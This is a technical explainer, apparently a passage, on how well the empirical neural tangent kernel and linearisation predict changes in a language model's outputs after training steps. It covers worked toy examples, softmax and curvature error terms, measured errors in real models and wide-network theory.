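# When the neural tangent kernel predicts how training changes a language model's outputs

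## Gradient steps, Jacobians and the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel is a function of two inputs to a neural network that measures how far a small training step on one input moves the network's output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced it in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) to study how very wide networks learn. Researchers now also use it to estimate how training a language model on one piece of text changes its predictions on another. The estimate is a first-order approximation, which treats the outputs as changing linearly with the weights. Real networks are nonlinear, so the estimate must fail once the weights have moved far enough, and researchers disagree about how far that is.

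### What a language model outputs

A language model receives a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score as a candidate for the next place. These scores are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns the list of logits $z$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

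Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. Researchers often work with the log-probability $\log p_i$ because the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

During training the text itself supplies the right answer at each position, namely the token that really came next. The cross-entropy loss is minus the log-probability that the model gave to that token. At probability 0.9 the loss is about 0.11; at probability 0.2 it is about 1.61. In terms of logits, the loss for a target token $t$ is $-z_t+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and its derivative with respect to logit $i$ is

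$$r_i=p_i-y_i$$

where $y$ is the "one-hot" target, with a 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. The vector $r$ is the residual. It is negative for the correct token, positive for all the others, and it shrinks towards zero as the model becomes confident and right.

### What one gradient step does

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, millions or billions of them, and $\theta$ stands for the whole list. The gradient of the loss holds one derivative per weight: how fast the loss rises as that weight rises. Plain gradient descent moves every weight a little way against its derivative,

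$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L$$

where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the move. (Most language models train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's move, and the formula for the kernel then needs changing.)

To get from weights to outputs one needs the Jacobian. For an input $x$, the Jacobian $J(x)$ is a table with a row for each logit and a column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that logit changes with that weight. Multiplying the table by the actual weight change gives the one-step prediction for the logits on some other text $o$:

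$$\Delta z(o)\approx J(o)\,\Delta\theta$$

This much holds for any optimizer. The sign is $\approx$ because the Jacobian itself shifts as the weights move, which leaves a remainder.

Now suppose that the step was plain gradient descent on a single training text $u$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is the Jacobian on $u$, transposed, times the residual on $u$. Putting that into the prediction gives

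$$\Delta z(o)\approx-\eta\,J(o)J(u)^{\top}r(u)=-\eta\,K(o,u)\,r(u)$$

and $K(o,u)=J(o)J(u)^{\top}$ is the empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK. "Empirical" marks it as the kernel of an actual network at its current weights, as opposed to the idealised kernel of an infinitely wide one. Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, build their account of fine-tuning on this decomposition. For longer texts they add up one such term for each token of the training response.

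The learning rate only scales the result. The residual gives the correction that the training example requires for each vocabulary token. The kernel converts a correction on $u$ into a change in the logits on $o$. It is a square matrix with one row and one column per vocabulary token, and its entry $(i,j)$ is the inner product of the gradient of logit $i$ on $o$ and the gradient of logit $j$ on $u$. The entry is large when both logits depend on the same weights in the same way. If the gradients are perpendicular, the entry is zero, and the correction to logit $j$ on $u$ has no first-order effect on logit $i$ on $o$. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes the kernel as a measure of how similarly two examples respond to a tiny weight update.

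The formula doesn't depend on the right answer for $o$, so training on $u$ can make the predictions on $o$ better or worse. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with handwritten digits. A step on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" on images of other digits that the network treats as similar. Since 4s and 9s look alike, training on either class keeps adding some probability to that class on images of the other.

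The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) derive the kernel in three lines and then list the obstacles to using it. The kernel contains a sum over every parameter, which means trillions of terms for the strongest networks, and it changes as the parameters change. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the kernel for a single pair of texts is a table with 2.5 billion entries. Making one prediction doesn't require writing out this table, because the product $J(u)^{\top}r(u)$ is the ordinary gradient, and one more differentiation gives its product with $J(o)$.

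### A case where the prediction is exact

The last stage of a language model is simple enough to work by hand. Everything before it turns the text into a vector of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and the final "unembedding" matrix $W$ turns that vector into logits: $z=Wh$. Suppose that training changes only $W$ and freezes all the other weights. (The model must also not reuse $W$ to encode its input tokens, as some do.) The gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is then $r(u)\,h(u)^{\top}$, and after one step the logits on $o$ have changed by

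$$\Delta W\,h(o)=-\eta\,\big(h(u)\cdot h(o)\big)\,r(u)$$

The first-order estimate is exact here because the logits are linear in $W$. The kernel reduces to one number, the inner product of the two hidden states, and each token's logit changes in proportion to only that token's own residual.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the training text. The second token is the target, and the learning rate times the kernel is 0.5.

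| Token | Probability on $u$ | Target | Residual | Change in logit on $o$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1 | −0.8 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.05 |

The target's logit rises on $o$, and most of the matching fall is in the logit of the token that the model had wrongly favoured on $u$. All three changes would be zero if the hidden states were perpendicular, and their signs would flip if the hidden states pointed in opposing directions.

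In real models the hidden states mostly point in similar directions. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, measured the cosine similarity between hidden states of different samples and found averages of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, two small open models. All the values were above zero. A step on $W$ alone would therefore have raised the target token's logit in all of those contexts, including ones where the token makes no sense. When the earlier weights train too, Tomihari's decomposition of the kernel adds a second term, built from the derivatives of the hidden states, which lets the model discriminate better between contexts. The kernel's prediction of the logit change is then no longer exact, because hidden states are not linear in the weights that produce them.

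### From one step to a training run

Training takes many thousands of such steps and happens in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and teaches the model to predict the next token over a very large body of text. Nearly everything the model can do with language comes from this stage. Even a small research run, such as the one in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* by Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), used 3 billion tokens for a model of 150 million weights.

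Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights, on much less data, to fit the model to a task or a style of answering. Sometimes a couple of dozen examples are enough, and Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) wrote *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* partly to explain why a model with a hundred million weights can train on so few without overfitting.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that freezes a pretrained matrix $W$ and trains an addition to it, $\Delta W=BA$, where $B$ is tall and thin and $A$ is short and wide. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and the Jacobian needs columns only for $A$ and $B$. The model is still not linear in the trained numbers, because $BA$ multiplies two sets of them together. The unembedding example would therefore no longer be exact with LoRA,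 even if nothing else trained.

### Three claims about many steps

People who say that a network "trains like its kernel" can mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is one-step accuracy, which means that multiplying the Jacobian at the current weights by the actual update gives nearly the right change in outputs at each step. The Jacobian can be recomputed before every step. The fixed-kernel approximation is a stronger claim, that the kernel at the end of the run is nearly the same as at the start, so it only needs to be computed once. Malladi and colleagues treat these as separate conditions and require both in their definition of "kernel behavior". The remaining claim is that the linearised model, trained separately, ends up making the same predictions as the real network. This model is the straight-line expansion of the network around some reference weights. The two stronger claims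 are connected because, as Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues note in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020), when steps are tiny and the kernel stays constant from some moment on, training the real network is equivalent to training the network linearised at that moment.

In the unembedding example, all three claims hold. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, observe that a network and its linearisation are identical when only the last layer trains. In general, some of the claims can hold while others fail, as a toy network with a single weight $w$ shows. Its output is $w^2$ on text $u$ and $w$ on text $o$. Training starts at $w=1$ and raises the output on $u$ from 1 to 9, which takes a thousand steps that each increase $w$ by 0.002, ending at $w=3$.

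At each step, the predicted change in $u$ is $2w\times0.002$, and the true change is larger by $0.002^2$, or four millionths. This error is never more than a thousandth of the predicted change, and over the whole run the errors add up to 0.004, while $u$ rises by 8. The prediction for $o$ is exact. The one-step predictions stay this accurate even though the kernel of $u$ with itself, $(2w)^2$, grows from 4 to 36.

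The linearised model is no more accurate than the fixed kernel. Expanded around $w=1$, its output on $u$ is $2w-1$, which reaches 9 only at $w=5$. Its output on $o$ is then 5, whereas the real network's is 3. Both models fit the training text $u$ perfectly and differ only on $o$, the text whose output the kernel was supposed to predict.

Real networks show the same split. Fort and colleagues trained image classifiers and found that the kernel changed rapidly within the first few epochs (passes through the data) and soon outperformed the initial kernel by a factor of three. In *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See*, Sukumar and Thayasiyam (2026) analyse small updates to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They use the chain rule to factor the gradient into Jacobian and residual, which is exact whichever weights one trains. They don't use the theorem about infinitely wide networks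 because they found by measurement that its assumptions didn't hold.

For fine-tuned language models the kernel appears steadier. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) compares inner products of hidden states in LLaMA 3-8B before and after fine-tuning, using an alignment score that equals 1 when the two tables of inner products are proportional. The scores range from 0.95 to 0.99 on a set of yes/no questions and from 0.92 to 0.97 on a set of science questions, and almost all of the change happens in the first epoch. These scores don't show that the kernel is fixed, and the paper doesn't claim that they do. The score ignores overall growth, and the inner products give only the unembedding matrix's part of the kernel. A score of 0.92 is also weaker evidence of a steady kernel than it looks, because the toy network gets 0.91 when scored the same way over its two texts.

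Some uses of the kernel work even if it changes during training. Ren and Sutherland need only the relative influence of one example on the others to stay roughly stable, and they point out that a fixed kernel is sufficient but not necessary for this. Meterez and colleagues tested the linearised model by training it from checkpoints of their pretraining run and putting the resulting weights back into the real network. From late checkpoints, the loss stayed close to that of the original run for 5 to 10% of the training budget, but from the earliest checkpoints it departed from the original almost immediately.

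### Four views

Researchers have given four broad answers to when the approximation can be trusted. The oldest, which Lee and colleagues worked out in detail, is that a network with enough width and a small enough learning rate stays close to its linearisation around its initial weights throughout training. The second is that the approximation holds in fine-tuning because the weights tend to stay near their pretrained values. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) add an explicit penalty to keep them there. The third is much less hopeful. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) show that an infinitely wide network either follows a fixed kernel or learns new internal features, but never both, and they regard feature learning as the whole point of pretraining. The fourth, from Meterez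 and colleagues, is that the linearised model is good for a stretch of training around the current weights and then has to be recomputed.

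## The error terms of a single step

The four views differ on the size of the remainder, the part of the actual output change that the first-order prediction misses. For a single step, calculus gives its exact form. The error has two sources. First, the network is nonlinear, so the logits don't move in a straight line when the weights do. Second, when predicting log-probabilities, the softmax adds error even if the logits move exactly as predicted.

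### How the error grows with the step

Take one logit $z_i$ on some text and expand it to second order in the weight change:

$$z_i(\theta+\Delta\theta)=z_i(\theta)+J_i\,\Delta\theta+\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}\nabla^2 z_i\,\Delta\theta+\dots$$

Here $J_i$ is the logit's row of the Jacobian, and $\nabla^2 z_i$ is its Hessian, the table of second derivatives for every pair of weights. For plain gradient descent with gradient $g$, the weight change is $-\eta g$, and so

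$$\Delta z_i=-\eta\,J_i\,g+\tfrac{\eta^2}{2}\,g^{\top}\nabla^2 z_i\,g+\dots$$

The prediction is proportional to the learning rate, and the leading error is proportional to its square. Dividing the learning rate by ten divides the prediction by ten and the error by about a hundred, so the relative error falls tenfold. Covering the same distance then takes ten steps, but if one recomputes the Jacobian before each step, their errors add up to about a tenth of the single large step's error.

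There is also an exact expression, with no dots at the end. As the weights travel in a straight line from $\theta$ to $\theta+\Delta\theta$, the logits change at a rate set by the Jacobian at each point on the way. Adding up these changes gives

$$\Delta z=\left(\int_0^1 J(\theta+s\,\Delta\theta)\,ds\right)\Delta\theta$$

The bracketed term is the Jacobian averaged along the step. The first-order prediction replaces this average with the Jacobian at the start of the step. The Jacobian at the midpoint would be a much better approximation, with an error that scales with the cube of the learning rate. But computing it requires moving the weights halfway, and it is just as easy to take the full step and compute the new logits directly.

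The averaged form leads directly to a bound, which *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) proves for its own setting. Suppose that the Jacobian changes by at most $L_J$ for each unit of distance that the weights move. This number is the Jacobian's Lipschitz constant. A fraction $s$ of the way along the step, the Jacobian differs from its starting value by at most $L_J\,s\,\|\Delta\theta\|$, and $s$ averages one half over the step, so

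$$\|\Delta z-J\,\Delta\theta\|\le\frac{L_J}{2}\,\|\Delta\theta\|^2$$

The constant only has to hold along the step itself, but it is still hard to calculate for a large language model. So the bound shows how the error scales but doesn't give a usable estimate of its size.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network with any curvature multiplies two weights together, so that its output is $ab$. Let both weights start at 1, let the target be 2, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(ab-2)^2$. The residual is then $-1$, the output rises at rate 1 with each weight, and a gradient step adds $\eta$ to both. The first-order prediction for the output change is $2\eta$. The actual change is

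$$(1+\eta)^2-1=2\eta+\eta^2$$

| Learning rate | Predicted change | Actual change | Error as a share of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0201 | 0.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.21 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 25% |

At a learning rate of 0.5, the predicted output equals the target, while the real output overshoots to 2.25. Larger learning rates overshoot further, and beyond some point training diverges. The averaged Jacobian accounts for the whole difference. Both of its entries grow from 1 to $1+\eta$ during the step, so they average $1+\eta/2$, and multiplying that by the total weight change of $2\eta$ gives $2\eta+\eta^2$. The bound is tight here too. The Jacobian moves exactly as far as the weights do, so $L_J=1$, and the bound is half the squared length of the step, or $\eta^2$, which equals the prediction's error.

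The relative error of the first-order prediction depends on the direction of a step as well as its length. Suppose that training on some other example had raised $a$ by $\eta$ and lowered $b$ by $\eta$. The first-order prediction would be no change, and the actual change would be $-\eta^2$. The remainder would be as large as before, but it would make up the entire change.

Small residuals make the prediction more accurate. If the target were 1.1 instead of 2, a learning rate of 0.5 would move each weight by only 0.05. The predicted change would be 0.1 and the actual change 0.1025, so the error would be 2.5% instead of 25%. In this network the error is $\eta^2$ times the squared residual times the current output. Malladi and colleagues find the same pattern in a two-layer linear network, where the only higher-order term of a step scales with the squared residual. They argue partly on this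 basis that fine-tuning can be nearly linear if it starts with small residuals, even though pretraining was not.

LoRA's product $BA$ produces the same kind of error. Zheng and Proutiere (2026), in *Curvature-Guided LoRA*, write the new product as

$$BA\approx B_0A_0+B_0\,\Delta A+\Delta B\,A_0$$

and neglect $\Delta B\,\Delta A$, which is the matrix version of the $\eta^2$ above. In LoRA's usual starting position $B_0$ is zero and $A_0$ is random. The gradient for $A$ contains a factor of $B$, so on the very first step $A$ doesn't move and the neglected product is exactly zero. From the second step on, both matrices move and the term appears. The layers above the LoRA matrices bring their own curvature on every step, including the first.

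### Curvature from the softmax

In the earlier three-token example, the logits on $o$ changed by exactly the predicted −0.35, +0.40 and −0.05. If we assume that the model gives the tokens the same probabilities on $o$ as on $u$, namely 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, we can calculate the change in the log-probability of the second token, the target.

Write $\delta_i$ for the change in logit $i$. To first order, the log-probability of token $t$ changes by its own logit change minus the average logit change under the model's probabilities:

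$$\Delta\log p_t\approx\delta_t-\sum_j p_j\,\delta_j$$

The average is $0.7(-0.35)+0.2(0.40)+0.1(-0.05)=-0.17$, so the predicted rise in the target's log-probability is 0.57, and the actual rise is 0.52. The target's probability goes from 0.20 to 0.34, compared with a predicted 0.35.

All of this error comes from the softmax, and the exact formula shows how. Subtracting the old log-probability from the new one gives

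$$\Delta\log p_t=\delta_t-\log\sum_j p_j\,e^{\delta_j}$$

For small changes, $e^{\delta}$ is about $1+\delta+\delta^2/2$ and $\log(1+x)$ is about $x-x^2/2$. Putting these in and keeping terms up to second order turns the logarithm into the mean of the logit changes plus half their variance, both taken under the model's probabilities:

$$\Delta\log p_t\approx\delta_t-\operatorname{E}_p[\delta]-\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}_p[\delta]$$

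The variance in the example is 0.089. Subtracting half of it lowers the prediction from 0.570 to 0.525 and the error from 0.050 to 0.005. The third-order term removes nearly all of the remaining error. Halving the learning rate would have cut the original error to 0.012, close to the factor of four expected from the square law.

The correction is the same for every token in the vocabulary, because it doesn't depend on the index $t$. It therefore cancels when one compares two candidates for the same position, and the change in their log-probability ratio is the difference of their logit changes. The correction is also never positive, so a first-order prediction made from correct logit changes always overstates the new log-probability, whether the token's probability rises or falls. The full error, with all higher terms included, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the old probabilities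 to the new ones, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. In the example, this divergence is 0.050, the difference between 0.57 and 0.52.

Adding more terms helps only if the series converges. *Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026) shows that if the logits move linearly, the series is sure to converge while the spread of the logit changes, the largest minus the smallest, is below $\pi$. This bound arises because a Taylor series converges only as far out as the function's nearest singularity, which may lie at a complex value of the step. The exponentials in the softmax are always positive for real steps, but they can cancel at complex ones because $e^{i\pi}=-1$. For two tokens with equal logits the limit is exactly $\pi$, and a gap between the two logits raises it. The spread in the three-token example is 0.75, well below $\pi$.

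Sao also trained six small architectures to convergence, then took single gradient steps of different lengths from each. None lost accuracy while the largest spread over the data stayed below $\pi$, and most of the collapses began when it was between $\pi$ and $10\pi$. A purely linear model, in which the softmax is the only source of curvature, failed almost exactly at $\pi$.

Even when the series converges, its first few terms can be inaccurate. Suppose that two tokens each have probability one half and a step raises one logit by 3, just inside the limit for convergence. The first-order prediction is that the token's log-probability rises by 1.5, which would put its probability at an impossible 2.24. The actual rise is 0.64. Including the variance correction lowers the prediction to 0.375, which gives a valid probability but is still well below the actual rise.

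### Whole sequences

Language models are usually evaluated on whole texts, where each position contributes a first-order term and a softmax correction to the change in total log-probability. The first-order terms can have either sign, but the corrections are never positive, so the corrections accumulate across positions.

If the logit changes at every position of a 200-token answer have a standard deviation of 0.1, the first-order prediction overestimates each token's log-probability by half the variance, or 0.005. An error that small would hardly show in a test on single tokens, but over the whole answer it adds up to 1.0, which makes the predicted probability 2.7 times too high. At 2,000 tokens the factor is about 22,000.

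The relative error depends on whether the first-order terms cancel. On a text very similar to the training text, most of them are positive, so the predicted rise grows with length as fast as the correction does, and the relative error is no worse than for a single token. On a less related text, the terms partly cancel. If they have typical sizes of 0.1 and random signs, 200 of them typically add up to only about 1.4 in magnitude, so a correction of 1.0 could turn a predicted rise into a fall.

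Text sampled from the model itself is the extreme case. The residual at every position averages to zero under the model's own probabilities, so the first-order change in the log-probability of its samples is zero on average for any update. The actual average change is exactly minus the KL divergence, summed over positions. Any update that alters the model's probabilities therefore makes its earlier samples less likely on average, by an amount that first-order theory cannot predict.

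Comparing two answers doesn't remove the problem either. The corrections cancel between two tokens at the same position, but two answers soon have different preceding words, and the logit changes may vary much more in one context than in the other. A simple remedy is to use the first-order prediction only for the logits and then apply the softmax exactly. This takes almost no extra computation and leaves only the network's error.

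### What the linearised model keeps

Both kinds of error carry over to the loss. Let $\rho$ be the remainder in the logits on some text, $r$ the residual there, and $p$ and $p'$ the probabilities before and after the step. Then, with no approximation,

$$\Delta L=r^{\top}J\,\Delta\theta+r^{\top}\rho+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p')$$

The first-order prediction of the change in loss is $r^{\top}J\,\Delta\theta$. The network's curvature contributes $r^{\top}\rho$, which can raise or lower the loss. The KL term comes from the softmax and can only raise the loss. *DV-Lens* (2026), a study of how language models organise their parameters, defines the same quantities for a finite change in the weights, averaged over data. This separates the exact logit remainder from the effect of the softmax.

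For small steps the same split appears in the Hessian of the loss:

$$\nabla^2L=J^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)J+\sum_i r_i\,\nabla^2 z_i$$

The product on the left is the Gauss-Newton matrix. Its quadratic form for a step $\Delta\theta$ is the variance of the predicted logit changes, and half of that variance is the softmax correction from the three-token example. The sum on the right is the curvature of the network itself, with each logit's Hessian weighted by that logit's residual.

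The linearised model keeps the Gauss-Newton matrix but drops the sum involving the logits' second derivatives, which are zero because its logits are linear in the weights. It keeps the higher-order softmax terms because it passes those logits through a real softmax. Meterez and colleagues tested this model and a simpler one that replaces the loss with a quadratic built from the Gauss-Newton matrix alone. They chose that matrix over the full Hessian because its curvature is never negative, so the quadratic cannot fall without limit in any direction. They left a closer study of the dropped sum to future work.

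In the two-weight network, the Gauss-Newton matrix at the start has a 1 in all four places. The second term is the residual, −1, times the network's own Hessian, which has 0s on the diagonal and 1s off it. The two terms add up to the identity matrix, so dropping the second one doubles the calculated curvature along the direction of the step.

| Learning rate | Actual loss after the step | Using the full Hessian | Using the Gauss-Newton matrix |
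|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.312 | 0.310 | 0.320 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | −0.250 | 0 |

For small steps, the full Hessian is necessarily more accurate. Above a learning rate of about 0.24, the Gauss-Newton version is more accurate, and at 0.5 the full expansion predicts a negative loss, which is impossible for a squared error. This is only one toy network, but it shows that the linearised model can be the more accurate approximation at the step sizes people use.

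The dropped term should matter less in a well-trained model. The residual can stay large on any single text, because even a perfect model can't always predict the next word. But if the model's probabilities match how often each word follows a given context, the residuals average to zero over the possible next words. The residual-weighted curvature then averages to zero too, while the Gauss-Newton matrix stays the same because it doesn't depend on which word actually comes next. This may be one reason Meterez and colleagues found better agreement from late checkpoints, though they don't test it.

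### Measured errors in language models

The formulas don't determine the step size at which a real model leaves the linear regime. In *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026) measured it for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an open model with 4 billion weights. They took 100 facts such as "The capital of France is ..." and, for each, computed the gradient of the correct answer's logit with respect to the weights of layer 10. They then moved those weights a fixed distance along that gradient. Because they scaled the gradient to length 1, the predicted rise in the logit is the step size times the gradient's original length. They fitted a straight line to the 100 facts, with the actual rise plotted against the predicted rise.

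| Step size | Slope | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | above 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.19 |

A slope of 1 means that the logits rose as much as predicted, and R² is the share of the variation between facts that the line accounts for. For steps up to 0.001, the prediction is almost perfect. At 0.01, the logits rise by about a tenth less than predicted, but the prediction still ranks the facts well. At 0.1, they rise by only about a fifth of the predicted amount, and the prediction gives little indication of which facts' logits rose most.

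The middle of the table fits the square law. A shortfall of 11% at 0.01 should become about 1% at 0.001 and 0.1% at 0.0001, and the measured slopes of 0.99 and 1.00 agree. At 0.1, the same rule gives a shortfall of 110%, which would make the logits fall slightly. They rose instead, so higher-order terms must already be large there. The slope of 0.97 at the smallest step doesn't fit, and rounding is the most likely cause because the changes at that step are tiny.

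This test is favourable to the first-order approximation. Chang and colleagues changed only one layer, whereas ordinary training changes all of them together, and interactions between layers account for a large part of a network's curvature. They followed one logit, so the softmax added no error. Most importantly, they moved the weights in the direction that raises that logit fastest, which makes the first-order term as large as it can be for a step of that length. When one trains on one text and predicts the effect on another, the update may be almost perpendicular to the gradient of the logit being predicted. The first-order term is then small, and a remainder of the same size as in this test could be most of the change, as in the case where $a$ rose and $b$ fell. The thresholds in the table are best read as upper limits for that use.

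The linearisation's error can be much larger when the step is in a less favourable direction. *Linearized subspace refinement framework to expose hidden accuracy in trained neural networks* (2026), which doesn't deal with language models, computes the weight change that best corrects a trained network's errors according to its linearisation. The linearised loss falls steadily along that direction, but the real loss falls only very slightly for very short steps and then departs from the prediction. Such a correction can require long moves in directions where the Jacobian is small, and the remainder is likely to dominate for those moves.

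The closest test for updates to a whole language model is in *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), which estimates how much each training example contributes to a model. The test uses GPT-2, with 124 million weights, and 20 random subsets of a training batch. For each subset, it compares the predicted and actual changes in validation loss after one step of plain stochastic gradient descent. At a learning rate of 0.001, the first-order prediction was generally within 5%, and adding the second-order term brought the error under 2%. At 0.0001, the figures were 10% and 4%.

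The error should have shrunk with the smaller learning rate. The paper attributes the reversal to numerical error, because the true change in loss is then so small that rounding inflates any ratio involving it. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the square law, but it does show that most of the error at these step sizes is second-order, since one extra term removes more than half of it. The averages also leave out the most extreme 20% of the ratios, to exclude subsets that hardly changed the loss. A first-order prediction is least reliable for those subsets, so 5% probably understates the error for an arbitrary pair of texts. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) also includes a second-order term when it analyses changes in loss on single data points, but reports that the term made little difference.

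*Efficient Ensemble for Fine-tuning Language Models on Multiple Datasets* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures the error over complete fine-tuning runs, treating each as one large step from the pretrained weights. It groups the runs by how far the weights moved, from 0.05% to 0.25% of the size of the pretrained weights. With LoRA on Llama-3.2-1B, the first-order error in the output rose from 0.0009 to 0.0054 over that range, a sixfold increase for a fivefold increase in distance. Across the five models, the error grew by a factor of 3 to 17, less than the factor of 25 that the square law would give. But the law describes moving further along one line, and these were separate runs that ended at different weights.

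Li and colleagues also measure the error relative to the size of the output, not the change in it. They report errors below 1% for LoRA. But if fine-tuning changed an output by 5%, an error of 1% of the output would be a fifth of the change the kernel is supposed to predict.

*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) takes the expansion one order further, using second derivatives to predict how much fine-tuning raises a model's loss on its pretraining data. The prediction was close at small fine-tuning learning rates, but less accurate at larger ones and for models pretrained on more tokens. It usually overestimated the increase in loss. In those cases, the loss must rise less steeply as fine-tuning moves the weights further than its curvature at the pretrained weights suggests, so a second-order correction can overshoot, just as a first-order prediction can.

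## The view that very wide networks train as fixed kernels

Short steps keep the first-order prediction accurate in any smooth network. The oldest of the four views is the stronger claim that, in a wide enough network, a single kernel computed before training stays accurate for the whole run, however much the outputs change.

Jacot and colleagues proved that fully connected networks train as fixed kernels in the limit of infinite width. In their set-up, known as the kernel parameterisation, the weights start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and each layer divides its sums by the square root of the number of neurons feeding it. As the hidden layers widen, the starting kernel depends less on the particular draw of weights and converges to a formula that involves only the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the starting weights. Their second theorem is that the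 kernel stays constant during training in this limit. The proof assumes a smooth nonlinearity, infinitely small steps and a bounded total training signal (roughly, the size of the residual added up over the run).

A fixed kernel makes training a solved problem, at least for squared loss, where the residual is the output minus the target. Let $X$ be the training set, $K$ its kernel matrix and $r_0$ the residuals at the start. After training for a time $t$, the output on another input $o$ has changed by

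$$\Delta f(o)=-K(o,X)\,K^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\eta Kt}\big)\,r_0$$

One can compute this for any $o$ without running gradient descent.

### Many weights, each moving a little

Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, show the mechanism in a network with one hidden layer of $n$ neurons and a single number $x$ as input:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,\sigma(w_i x)$$

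The output weights $v_i$ are fixed at $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and only the $w_i$ train. The derivative of the output with respect to $w_i$ is $v_i\,\sigma'(w_ix)\,x/\sqrt n$, so the kernel is

$$K(x,x')=\frac{x\,x'}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma'(w_ix)\,\sigma'(w_ix')$$

This is an average over neurons, and an average over many independent random neurons hardly varies from one draw to the next.

Suppose training has to raise the output at $x=1$ by 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let every neuron have slope 1 at the start and curvature of at most 1. If each weight moves by $1/\sqrt n$ in the direction of its $v_i$, it adds $1/n$ to the output to first order, and all $n$ together add 1. The second-order effect of each weight is at most $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt n}\cdot\tfrac1n$, so all $n$ second-order effects together add at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$.

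| Width | Move of each weight | Distance moved by all weights together | First-order change in output | Second-order change, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 1 | 1 | 0.0005 |

The last column is a worst case. The second-order effects have the random signs $v_i$, so they partly cancel, and their typical sum falls as $1/n$.

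Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the network's curvature, which shrinks as the width grows. A common explanation is that the weights of a wide network barely move, but they object that this is true only of each weight separately. The remainder depends on the distance that all the weights move together, which is the same at every width. Each weight affects only its own neuron, so the network's Hessian is diagonal and its largest eigenvalue is its largest entry, of order $1/\sqrt n$. The length of the gradient adds up contributions from all the neurons and stays of order 1. Liu and colleagues prove the same scaling, up to logarithmic factors, for deep fully connected, convolutional and residual networks. A wide enough network is therefore nearly linear within any fixed distance of its starting weights.

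### How fast the gap closes

Lee and colleagues turned the limit into a rate. Let $\lambda_{\min}$ and $\lambda_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the infinite-width kernel on the training set, and suppose that $\lambda_{\min}$ is above zero. For squared loss and full-batch gradient descent with

$$\eta<\frac{2}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda_{\max}}$$

the outputs of the network and of its linearised model stay within order $1/\sqrt n$ of each other throughout training, with probability close to 1. The change in the kernel has the same bound. Quadrupling the width therefore halves the guaranteed error.

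The theorem's learning-rate condition allows nearly every rate at which the linearised model can train, because gradient descent on that model diverges above $2/\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ is usually tiny compared with $\lambda_{\max}$. These rates are for the kernel parameterisation. In the usual parameterisation, which has no explicit $1/\sqrt n$ factors and starts from smaller weights instead, the equivalent rate is smaller by a factor of the width.

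In ReLU networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 images of digits for 131,072 steps, the kernel's change fell roughly as $1/n$, faster than the bound guarantees. A finite network's kernel still differs from the infinite-width formula by order $1/\sqrt n$ at the start of training, so the network's own eNTK predicted its training more accurately than the formula did.

Lee and colleagues' most persuasive example is a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer, trained on all 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They used momentum and batches of eight images, which the theorem doesn't cover. The network and its linearised model still had similar outputs, losses and accuracies throughout training. They concluded that many realistic networks may train in this regime.

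### Width or scale

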